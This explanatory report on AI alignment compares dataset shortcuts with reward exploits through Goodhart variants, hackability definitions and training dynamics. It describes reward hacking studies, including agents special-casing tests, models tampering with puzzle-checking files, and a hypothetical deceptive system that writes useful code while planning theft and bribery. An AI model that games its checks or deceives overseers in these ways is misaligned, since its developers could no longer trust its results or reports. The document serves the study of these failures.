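Alignment researchers describe this contrast as one between outer misalignment, where the training signal does not express what the developers want, and inner misalignment, where the signal does express it but the system learns something else. Shah and colleagues associate outer misalignment with incorrect feedback and inner misalignment with feedback that leaves several possibilities open. On that basis, exploits are a form of outer misalignment and dataset shortcuts a form of inner misalignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction, using CoinRun as its example of a correctly specified goal, and adds that a system can have both problems.

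The distinction is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers several framings of it, and they do not all classify the dataset shortcut the same way.

Under the first framing, a system that behaves competently but badly in a new environment has an outer failure if it would still earn a high reward from the original reward function, and an inner failure if it would earn a low one. Langosco and colleagues separate reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization in the same way. The invented coding agent has an outer failure, because its special-cased programs would still pass tests of the same kind. The scan classifier has an inner failure, because half its answers would be wrong when checked against correct labels at the new hospital. However, the boundary between high and low reward is a matter of judgement. *A Definition of Catastrophic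 Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does not specify what counts as low.

Ngo's refinement, numbered 1.5, classifies a failure by its main cause. The failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were mainly responsible, and inner if the main cause was the system's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others). Ngo suggests measuring this by how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. The coding agent's developers would have had to withdraw 300 rewards, while the scan classifier's developers had no wrong labels to correct.

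The second framing depends on what the system is trying to achieve. Ngo defines goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate with how highly the system values those outcomes. A system that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Most image classifiers probably have no goals in this sense, because they label pictures without estimating the value of any outcome. The dataset shortcut would then be neither inner nor outer misalignment, and its resemblance to CoinRun would depend on whether the CoinRun agent had goals.

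In the third framing, the system continues to learn after deployment. The failure is outer if better rewards during deployment could have corrected the system in time. A scan classifier that kept receiving correct labels at its new hospital would at least get evidence against relying on the marker, so the distinction between training cases and new cases would become less clear.

Even the first framing is hard to apply when people supply the reward. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). During training, programmers compare the proposals and merge the good ones. The system comes to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, and at first the best way to get them is to write useful code. Later it learns enough about the world to steal money and bribe people to click, whatever the code contains. Shah and colleagues consider this goal misgeneralization.

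In Ngo's first framing, whether the failure is inner or outer depends on how the original reward function would treat a bribed click. The failure is inner if the reward stands for a programmer's honest opinion of the code, since a bribed click would then earn nothing, and outer if the reward is the click itself, since the bribe would then earn full reward. Nobody took a bribe during training, so nothing that happened then can show which reading is right, and the reward for a bribed click cannot have influenced what the system learned. CoinRun is easier to classify because a program computes its reward, and anyone can run that program on a new level.

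Marking the training cases again avoids this difficulty because it depends only on rewards the system actually received. If every merged proposal was useful, a perfect judge would change none of the rewards, so the imagined system belongs with CoinRun and the hospital marker, regardless of what people would have said about bribes.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Now suppose the system was already planning the theft during training and wrote useful code only so that people would trust it. Shah and colleagues describe such a deceptive model and point out that in training it would behave exactly like a model that does what its designers intended. A judge who could read the system's plans would reject every proposal, while a judge of the code would accept them all.

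Which judge is right depends on what counts as good feedback. So far, the perfect judge has looked only at answers and actions. Developers could set a stricter standard, under which feedback is good only if it rewards right answers reached for the right reasons. The invented scan classifier never examined the lungs, so the stricter judge rejects all 950 of its right answers. The classifier's share of undeserved rewards rises from zero to 95%, while the coding agent's stays at 30% if the agent solved the other 650 tasks honestly. The dataset shortcut now counts as an exploit, and a more thorough one than the agent's. CoinRun now counts as an exploit too, because the agent reached its coins by running to the right.

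Ngo accepts this consequence. In a footnote to the post, Ngo considers proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. If these proposals worked, more and more failures would count as outer misalignment, because the developers could have penalised the activity that led to them. Ngo regards this as an advantage, because errors in the reward are easier to see and therefore to fix.

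*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gives the stricter standard some support. In its experiment, a model cheated more after training on honest answers and the reasoning written before them. The researchers conclude that developers might have to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. But one reader, in the comments, distinguishes between the reasoning a model writes out and the hidden computation that produces its answer. Training on a text clearly makes a model more likely to write the reasoning in it, though the model could still produce the same answers through a different hidden computation. A scan classifier writes no reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about it.

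The stricter standard is also hard to apply. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to apply it to language models answering difficult science questions. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the correct answer by guessing, searching or some other method that bypasses the skill the question was supposed to test. An automatic judge classified between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct as hacked, depending on the model. The true rates are probably higher, because the judge caught only 61% of the hacked solutions that specialists identified among 300 they reviewed.

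Even specialists need an agreed list of acceptable methods. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a set of six matched. The researchers count this as hacking because the model replaced the intended derivation with a numerical search. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is correct. The only possible objection is that the question was meant to test something else.

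Written reasoning can also mislead. In the multiple-choice experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that models often worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. An AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B did this on about 66% of the test questions. During training, A was always correct, so a judge who read the reasoning would have seen sound mathematics followed by the right option, and would have had no reason to withhold the reward.

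The remaining option is to inspect what the network computes. Shah and colleagues suggest that this might let developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but warn that a deceptive model might learn to deceive developers here too. Developers would also have to know which reasons are good. As Geirhos and colleagues note, developers of medical networks may want them to do better than people, and a network might do so by using signs of disease that doctors have overlooked. Developers who accepted only the doctors' reasons would reject that network along with the one that relies on hospital markers.

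Judging answers alone also has a drawback. By that standard, the feedback given to the deceptive system was perfect, even though it did not prevent the deception. But developers can apply the standard to past training in practice, and learn whether more accurate feedback on the same cases could have made a difference. The stricter standard loses that information because it treats a correct label and a mistaken reward as the same kind of error, so developers would have to separate the two again before choosing a remedy.

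### What counts as one case

Even a judge who considers only answers has to decide what counts as an answer. For the invented coding agent, each answer was a whole program, and the judge rejected 300 of them. But each of those programs gave the right output for every input in its tests. If each output counts as a separate answer, the perfect judge finds nothing wrong on the test inputs, and the programs fail only on other inputs. A special-cased program is then like the scan classifier, which also worked on the cases used to check it and failed elsewhere.

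A dataset shortcut can also resemble an exploit of a training signal. A trained classifier is itself a program, and its developers judge it by its score on test scans. If they wanted a program that detects pneumonia, but the test passes one that only recognises which hospital each scan came from, the test has counted a failure as a success. This doesn't affect what the network learns if the developers only read the score. But if they train many networks and keep the one with the highest score, the test helps determine which network they keep, much as a reward determines which behaviour an agent keeps. Even if all the labels are correct, this selection can favour the network that makes the best use of the hospital marker.

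## How closely does the cue track the target, and does training change that?

In the invented X-ray example, the hospital marker matches the label on 950 of 1,000 scans throughout training, because the classifier's answers do not change its training data. But an agent's behaviour helps to determine what it experiences next. A robot arm that moves at random seldom turns a brick over, so the height of the brick's bottom face is at first a fair sign of lifting. After the arm learns to turn bricks over, that height becomes a poor sign of lifting.

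### Where the training cases come from

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) state the difference formally in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*. In supervised learning, the examples come from a fixed distribution *D*, and training changes only the predictor. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is fixed, but the episodes come from a distribution *D*<sub>π</sub> that depends on the policy π. Each policy update changes this distribution, so popular training methods keep collecting new episodes.

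A classifier can therefore lower its loss only by giving better answers to the same pictures. An agent can also raise its reward by moving into situations that yield more reward, as the boat did when it stayed in the lagoon.

Some parts of an agent's experience are still outside its control. The CoinRun agent chose where to run but not where the coin was, so the coin stayed by the wall until the researchers moved it in some levels.

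A classifier can change its data after deployment, an effect that *Performative Prediction* (2020) named and formalised. If a bank charges higher interest to customers whom its model rates as risky, the higher payments make those customers more likely to default. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The number of books is then a worse cue than it was in the training data. The data can also change without anyone manipulating it. For example, a navigation system can make a road slow by recommending it to too many drivers.

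If the developers retrain the classifier on the new data, its earlier predictions will have helped shape its training set. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this cycle is a special case of the decision problem in reinforcement learning, in which each action is the choice of a model to deploy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) discusses a similar risk in a content recommender. The system is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks, so it could improve its score by predicting better or by changing the users. The correlations a classifier learns from are therefore fixed only within one round of training on already collected data.

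### Hackable proxies

The definition of hacking by Skalse and colleagues compares two reward functions, such as a proxy and a true reward, across a set of policies. Write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ improves the policy by one reward function and worsens it by the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

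Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. Ignoring the kitchen can then lose at most 1 point of true reward, and any improvement in the proxy adds at least 1 point.

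The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy gets the higher proxy reward even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable. Across all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, but the theorem includes both.

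The proof is simplest for policies that can remember the past. Suppose two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. An agent can choose between them at random at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily under both rewards.

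Any other policy π therefore has the same value as the mixture with λ = α under the first reward, and as the mixture with λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

By this standard, practically every imperfect proxy is hackable. The definition does not distinguish a proxy that misorders two nearly equal policies from one that rewards a disastrous policy. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. They stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be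 hacked. They also show that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies.

### Proxies that track the target until training begins

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the proxy's closeness to the true reward part of their definition of reward hacking. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture their aim under some familiar pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

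Their definition has two parts. A proxy is *r*-correlated if it has a correlation of *r* > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

*r* = E[(proxy − mean proxy) × (true − mean true)] / (σ<sub>proxy</sub> × σ<sub>true</sub>),

where E is the average under the base policy and each σ is a standard deviation. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. Average speed meets both conditions. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let traffic on the highway move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

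A cue can correlate closely with the target even when the output that scores highest on the cue is terrible by the target, as an invented one-step task shows. In this task, a language model answers one question at a time and produces three kinds of output.

| Output | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 1% | 2 | −1 |

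The mean proxy reward is 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51, and the mean true reward is 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48. The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means, or (0.49 − 0.02) − 0.51 × 0.48 ≈ 0.225. Both standard deviations are about 0.52, so the correlation is 0.225 / (0.52 × 0.52), or about 0.83. But the policy with the highest proxy reward produces only exploits. Its proxy reward is 2 and its true reward is −1, well below the base policy's 0.48, so the proxy is hackable.

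Training usually moves towards such an optimum gradually. Suppose each round doubles the relative frequency of good outputs, quadruples that of exploits, and leaves that of bad outputs unchanged. Converting the results back to percentages gives the following.

| Rounds of training | Good | Bad | Exploits | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
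| 2 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 72% | 5% | 23% | 1.19 | 0.48 | −0.78 |
| 6 | 43% | 1% | 56% | 1.56 | −0.13 | −0.97 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | −1 | Undefined |

The evaluator scores each kind of output the same way throughout training. Only the frequencies of the outputs change, and that is enough to reverse the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The original correlation came from good outputs scoring higher than bad ones, and training removes the bad ones first. Among the good outputs and exploits that remain, the exploits always get the higher proxy score. After two rounds the correlation has almost vanished, although the true reward is still higher than at the start. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that this kind of reversal is common across many environments and rewards, with further optimisation of an imperfect proxy lowering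 true performance beyond some critical point.

Every kind of output in this example was already possible under the original model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, emphasises that an error which is rare under the original model can become common simply because a procedure keeps favouring high scores. This can happen without any change to the model. Suppose a developer draws several outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With five draws, the mean true reward rises to 0.87, but with 100 draws, the chance of finding at least one exploit is 63% and the mean true reward falls to −0.27.

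Laidlaw and colleagues emphasise a different mechanism: optimisation takes the agent into situations the base policy hardly ever reaches. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation under human driving tells us little about what happens when cars stop there. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

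A rarer exploit can therefore make a proxy look better without making it safer. If the base policy in the invented task produced exploits once in 10,000 outputs instead of once in 100, with good and bad outputs about equally common, the correlation would be 0.998. The optimum would still be −1, though training would take longer to find it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a related result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showing that whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how often the difference between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. A single correlation does not capture how often that happens.

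Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings, including the traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic and insulin dosing for simulated patients with diabetes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's level. The median loss was about 25 times as large as the base policy's in the traffic simulator and eight times as large in the insulin task, where the proxy prioritized saving money. The researchers chose several of these settings because they were known examples of reward hacking, so the results support the definition but do not show how often correlated proxies fail.

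The definition depends heavily on the choice of base policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that a policy can do worse than a very good base policy without doing any harm, and that the definition does not distinguish a slight loss from a huge one. The definition can also miss exploits. After four rounds in the invented task, nearly a quarter of the outputs are exploits, but the definition does not yet count this as reward hacking because the mean true reward is 0.484, just above the original 0.480.

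The two definitions give different results for dataset shortcuts. When a classifier's training labels are correct, its proxy reward equals the true reward on every training picture. If developers measure true reward on pictures of the same kind, the two rewards have a correlation of 1 and the same optimum, so the proxy cannot be hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The classifier that relied on the position of stars and moons met Skalse and colleagues' definition only because the true reward included pictures that the proxy left out, and no policy could have brought those pictures into the training set.

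### Four versions of Goodhart's law

A common summary of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In the paper's terms, a regulator has a goal and uses a metric as a proxy for it.

| Variant | What goes wrong | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
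| Regressional | Choosing cases with a high metric also chooses cases where errors happened to raise it | Selection |
| Extremal | Very high values of the metric occur under conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds | Selection |
| Causal | An action changes the metric without changing the goal in the usual way | Intervention |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals takes advantage of the regulator's reliance on the metric | Another agent |

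Regressional errors can occur in a passive dataset. If developers train many classifiers and keep the one with the highest test score, that classifier was probably lucky as well as good, so its score will overstate its accuracy. This happens with any imperfect metric, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. In their simplest model, where the metric is the goal plus random noise, choosing higher scores still improves results on average, but by less than the scores suggest.

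The extremal variant is the closest to a dataset shortcut. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that a form of it occurs in machine learning when a model predicts outside the range of the original sample. The link between a hospital marker and pneumonia likewise holds only among scans from the original hospitals. But the causes differ, because they define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between goal and metric to collapse, whereas the shortcut fails because developers moved the classifier to a new hospital.

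The causal variant occurs only when someone or something acts. A teacher who changes the grades on a test breaks the link between grades and learning, and a robot that turns a brick over breaks the link between the brick's height and lifting. Neither link would break in a file of past grades or brick positions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that begins with a passive dataset. Length may correlate with quality because informative answers are both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting answers by the model's score then produces longer answers that are no better.

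Adversarial cases involve at least two parties. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, developers who train an agent supply an incentive, and the agent raises the metric in a way they had not considered. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart that works through an agent's response to an incentive. The causal variant alone can explain the robot arm's behaviour, whereas calling the arm adversarial would suggest that it has goals of its own.

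### A dataset shortcut inside reinforcement learning

Despite these differences, reinforcement learning can also produce dataset shortcuts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that could search the web and run Python programs. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it used.

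The researchers then added an irrelevant cue to every question of one type, with a separate training run for each cue. For the factual questions, they designed three cues to suggest searching: a line that looked like a label from a web index, the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. For the mathematics problems, they designed three cues to suggest programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, a line that tells a computer to run a file with Python, and the tag "CODE".

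The researchers isolated the effect of each cue by giving the trained model the same test questions with and without it. All three search cues made the model search more, although none made searching more useful for mathematics. The table gives the share of problems on which the model searched, both for new problems from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and for GSM8K, a set of school-level problems that the model had not trained on.

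| Cue used in training | DeepMath, without → with cue | GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The largest rise was 39.2 percentage points. For models trained without a cue, adding one to the test problems changed the rate by less than two points.

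The problem could easily have gone unnoticed if only accuracy had been measured. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. It could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more on the same problems, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The programming cues had almost no effect. On factual questions, they changed Python use by between −0.3 and 5.2 points, and models trained without any cue showed changes of about the same size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the model had learned to use each tool. During training, it learned to search usefully, and its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. It did not learn to make better use of Python, and its accuracy on held-out mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

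The programming cues might also have been less suggestive, so the researchers swapped the two sets. When search cues accompanied the mathematics problems, the model still did not learn to run Python in response. When programming cues accompanied the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The model therefore seemed to learn to respond to a cue only when it was also learning the task and the cue's meaning suited the tool. The evidence that competence matters is only tentative, because the researchers compared two tasks that differ in many ways and did not vary competence within either. They also ran each condition only once.

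Competence plausibly matters because the model had to search successfully before the reward could strengthen any link between the cue and searching. The researchers fixed which questions carried a cue, but if a model seldom benefits from a tool, training has few successful uses to link to that cue.

The effect also depended on how closely the cue tracked the type of question. For the answer-tag instruction, the researchers varied what share of the questions carrying the cue were factual.

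| Factual share of training questions with the cue | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The shortcut largely disappeared somewhere between 80% and 70%. The exact threshold is uncertain because the experiment used only one cue and one run at each level. Yang, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues or longer training.

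This failure has the structure of a dataset shortcut. Every reward went to a correct answer, apart from any mistakes by the model that checked the answers. The model being trained could not change which questions carried the cue, because the questions came from a fixed file. Judging each search, rather than only the final answer, would give a different result if the model had also searched needlessly during training, because correct final answers would then have earned rewards for pointless searches. When the researchers added a penalty for searches that a second model considered unnecessary, the cue's effect fell to 0.3 points or less.

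*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports on Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards that were random, wrong or based only on format. Models that had probably already seen the test problems learned to go directly from a familiar prompt to a memorised answer. This too was a shortcut inside reinforcement learning, but the case is less clear-cut because the training signal was also faulty.

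Whether training changes the correlation between a cue and the target therefore depends on whether the system can influence the cue. A language model that answers one prompt at a time can't control its prompts, just as a classifier can't control its pictures, so a cue in the prompt keeps its correlation with the target. The model does control its answers, and can produce long answers or special-cased programs more often if they get higher reward. An agent that works in many steps also has some control over its inputs, because each action affects what it sees next.

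A high correlation also has opposite implications for dataset shortcuts and proxy rewards. A model is more likely to learn a cue that closely tracks the target, as the tool-use experiment and the strengthened hospital cue both suggest, and developers can weaken the shortcut by adding cases where the cue is wrong. A proxy reward that closely tracks the true reward is usually desirable, and Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that it needs less protection against hacking. But that correlation describes the base policy's behaviour, so developers have to measure it again as the policy changes.

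## Does training find both in the same way?

Dataset shortcuts and exploits have a common cause only if training finds them in the same way. In both cases, training adjusts a network to improve its score. But a classifier is almost certain to encounter a cue that appears in most of its training pictures, while an agent learns only from what it has tried and may finish training without ever encountering an exploit.

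### How a classifier settles on an easy cue

Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss. For one picture, this loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With two possible labels, the picture pushes on the network's output with a strength of 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 when the network is undecided and only 0.01 when it is already 99% sure of the correct label.

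In the invented X-ray example, the hospital marker matched the label on 950 of 1,000 scans. Suppose a sign in the lungs matches the label on all 1,000 but is harder to extract. At the start, each scan pushes the network towards the lung sign with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 500. If the network learns the marker first, its loss is lowest when it gives 95% probability to the label the marker indicates. The 950 scans where the marker matches the label then push with a strength of 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each, for a total of 95. The total push towards the lung sign has fallen by about four fifths, and half of what remains comes from the 50 exceptions. If the marker had matched every label, the push would have fallen almost to zero.

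*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones and named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, their network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard remedies made no difference, but a penalty on large outputs restored the curved boundary. This supports the explanation, because the penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that the pushes die away.

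Networks can ignore the harder feature completely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) paired pictures so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the networks got 95.4% right when it had only the vehicles to learn from. This tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simple rules before complex ones is called simplicity bias.

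In another of their experiments, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while several more complex features each predicted it perfectly. Small networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right, but they got 100% right when the researchers removed that feature from the data. With the feature present, they got more than 98% of the training examples right, probably because they had memorised most of the exceptions. That would have removed the remaining pressure to learn a better feature.

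### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature whose predictivity and availability they could vary. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input.

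The shortcut carried information about the label, so some reliance on it was statistically justified. The researchers therefore measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in purely linear ones. For a simplified case, the researchers proved that availability affects a common kind of nonlinear network but not linear networks.

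Size had a similar effect in pictures. A network that could classify by the colour of either a circle or a square relied on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, a network relied more on the bird when the researchers removed parts of the background or its colour. Backgrounds fill most of the picture, which helps to explain why they so often become shortcuts.

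The distinction is less clear in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose as the cue became more closely correlated with the label. A developer who finds that a network relies on a cue may not be able to tell whether the cue's availability or its correlation with the label was responsible.

### What newer work has changed

The early experiments suggested that a network that finds an easy cue will keep relying on it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved this for one case and found signs of a limit. In its task, the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input matches the label in most examples. A small network with ordinary training learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and this suppresses its learning of the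 other two. It then classifies nearly all the examples that fit the cue correctly and nearly all the exceptions incorrectly, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the real rule without the cue.

The proof assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the real rule too, though it does not forget the cue. The X-ray calculation is consistent with this, since a fifth of the original pressure remained with 50 exceptions in 1,000.

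Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when a network should switch. They treat learning as a way of compressing the labels. A rule costs *L* bits to describe and wastes *D* bits on each of *N* examples because its predictions are imperfect, so its total cost is

*L* + *N* × *D*.

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.6 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 2,100 bits and uses 0.1 extra bits per example. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total up to 4,000 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer after that. These numbers are invented, but the researchers estimated real ones for networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, with misleading colours in the pictures. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of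 0.976.

More data did not always help, however. In some experiments the pictures carried watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did but took many examples to learn. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on shape, and with more data they relied on the watermarks instead. A dataset shortcut can therefore be a complex rule that networks learn because it predicts the training labels best, so a preference for simple rules does not fully explain shortcuts, even in classifiers.

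### How an agent comes to an exploit

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of an agent's own actions turned out well. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy produces behaviour *y*, and *A*(*y*) for the advantage of *y*, meaning how much more reward it earns than the policy's average. Training moves the network's weights along the policy gradient,

∇*J* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π(*y*) × *A*(*y*) × ∇log π(*y*),

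where ∇log π(*y*) is the change in the weights that makes *y* more likely. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a version of this formula for language models. Every behaviour counts in proportion to its current probability. Nobody can add up all possible behaviours, so the training program draws *n* attempts from the policy and uses their average instead:

(1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *A*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) × ∇log π(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>).

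A behaviour that never occurs among the attempts contributes nothing to this sum, however much reward it would have earned.

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, and training consists of 640,000 attempts (10,000 updates with 64 attempts each), the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>640,000</sup>, or about 47%. If two developers ran this training with different random numbers, there would be about an even chance that exactly one agent found the exploit. A classifier trained on 640,000 scans, also in batches of 64, would encounter the hospital marker in practically every batch. On average, about 61 of the 64 scans would push it towards using the marker and three would push it away.

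Even if an exploit appears once, training may not reinforce it. In GRPO, a popular training method, a model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 finds an exploit and gets a reward of 1 while the others fail and get 0, its advantage is about 3.9. If the other 15 attempts are legitimate solutions that also get 1, every advantage is zero and the exploit gets no reinforcement. Exploits therefore spread most easily on problems the model can't yet solve.

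### What the experiments show about discovery

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which two small language models worked on programming problems whose tests had loopholes. The runs included more than 19.3 million attempts, an average of about 59,000 each, so an exploit that occurs once in a million attempts would have had only a 6% chance of appearing in an average run. The exploits in these runs were more common than that, and the researchers measured how long each took to appear in half of all attempts.

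More attempts per problem could make models reach that point sooner, as the sampling argument predicts. Putting easy problems first also led to early exploits, possibly because it grouped the hard problems at the end, where exploits had few honest successes to compete against. But the exploit's initial frequency did not determine the timing. Some models that exploited the tests more often before training took longer to exploit them in half their attempts, and repeated runs of the same training gave different results.

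*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested which models find an exploit. The models could earn reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. Reinforcement learning alone led only two of eight models to tamper, and the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not tampered before, now did so in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1-8B still did not tamper.

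Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so this comparison does not prove that the cheating examples were responsible. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Exploits took hold later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. Reinforcement learning has more chances to reward a behaviour that is more common at the start.

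Some exploits may also never appear because the model rarely produces the behaviour that would be rewarded. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two settings in which a flawed evaluator favoured an irrelevant feature, such as a polite closing tone, but the model did not learn to produce it. The researchers suggest that the model rarely produced these features and that longer training might have changed the result, but they did not test this.

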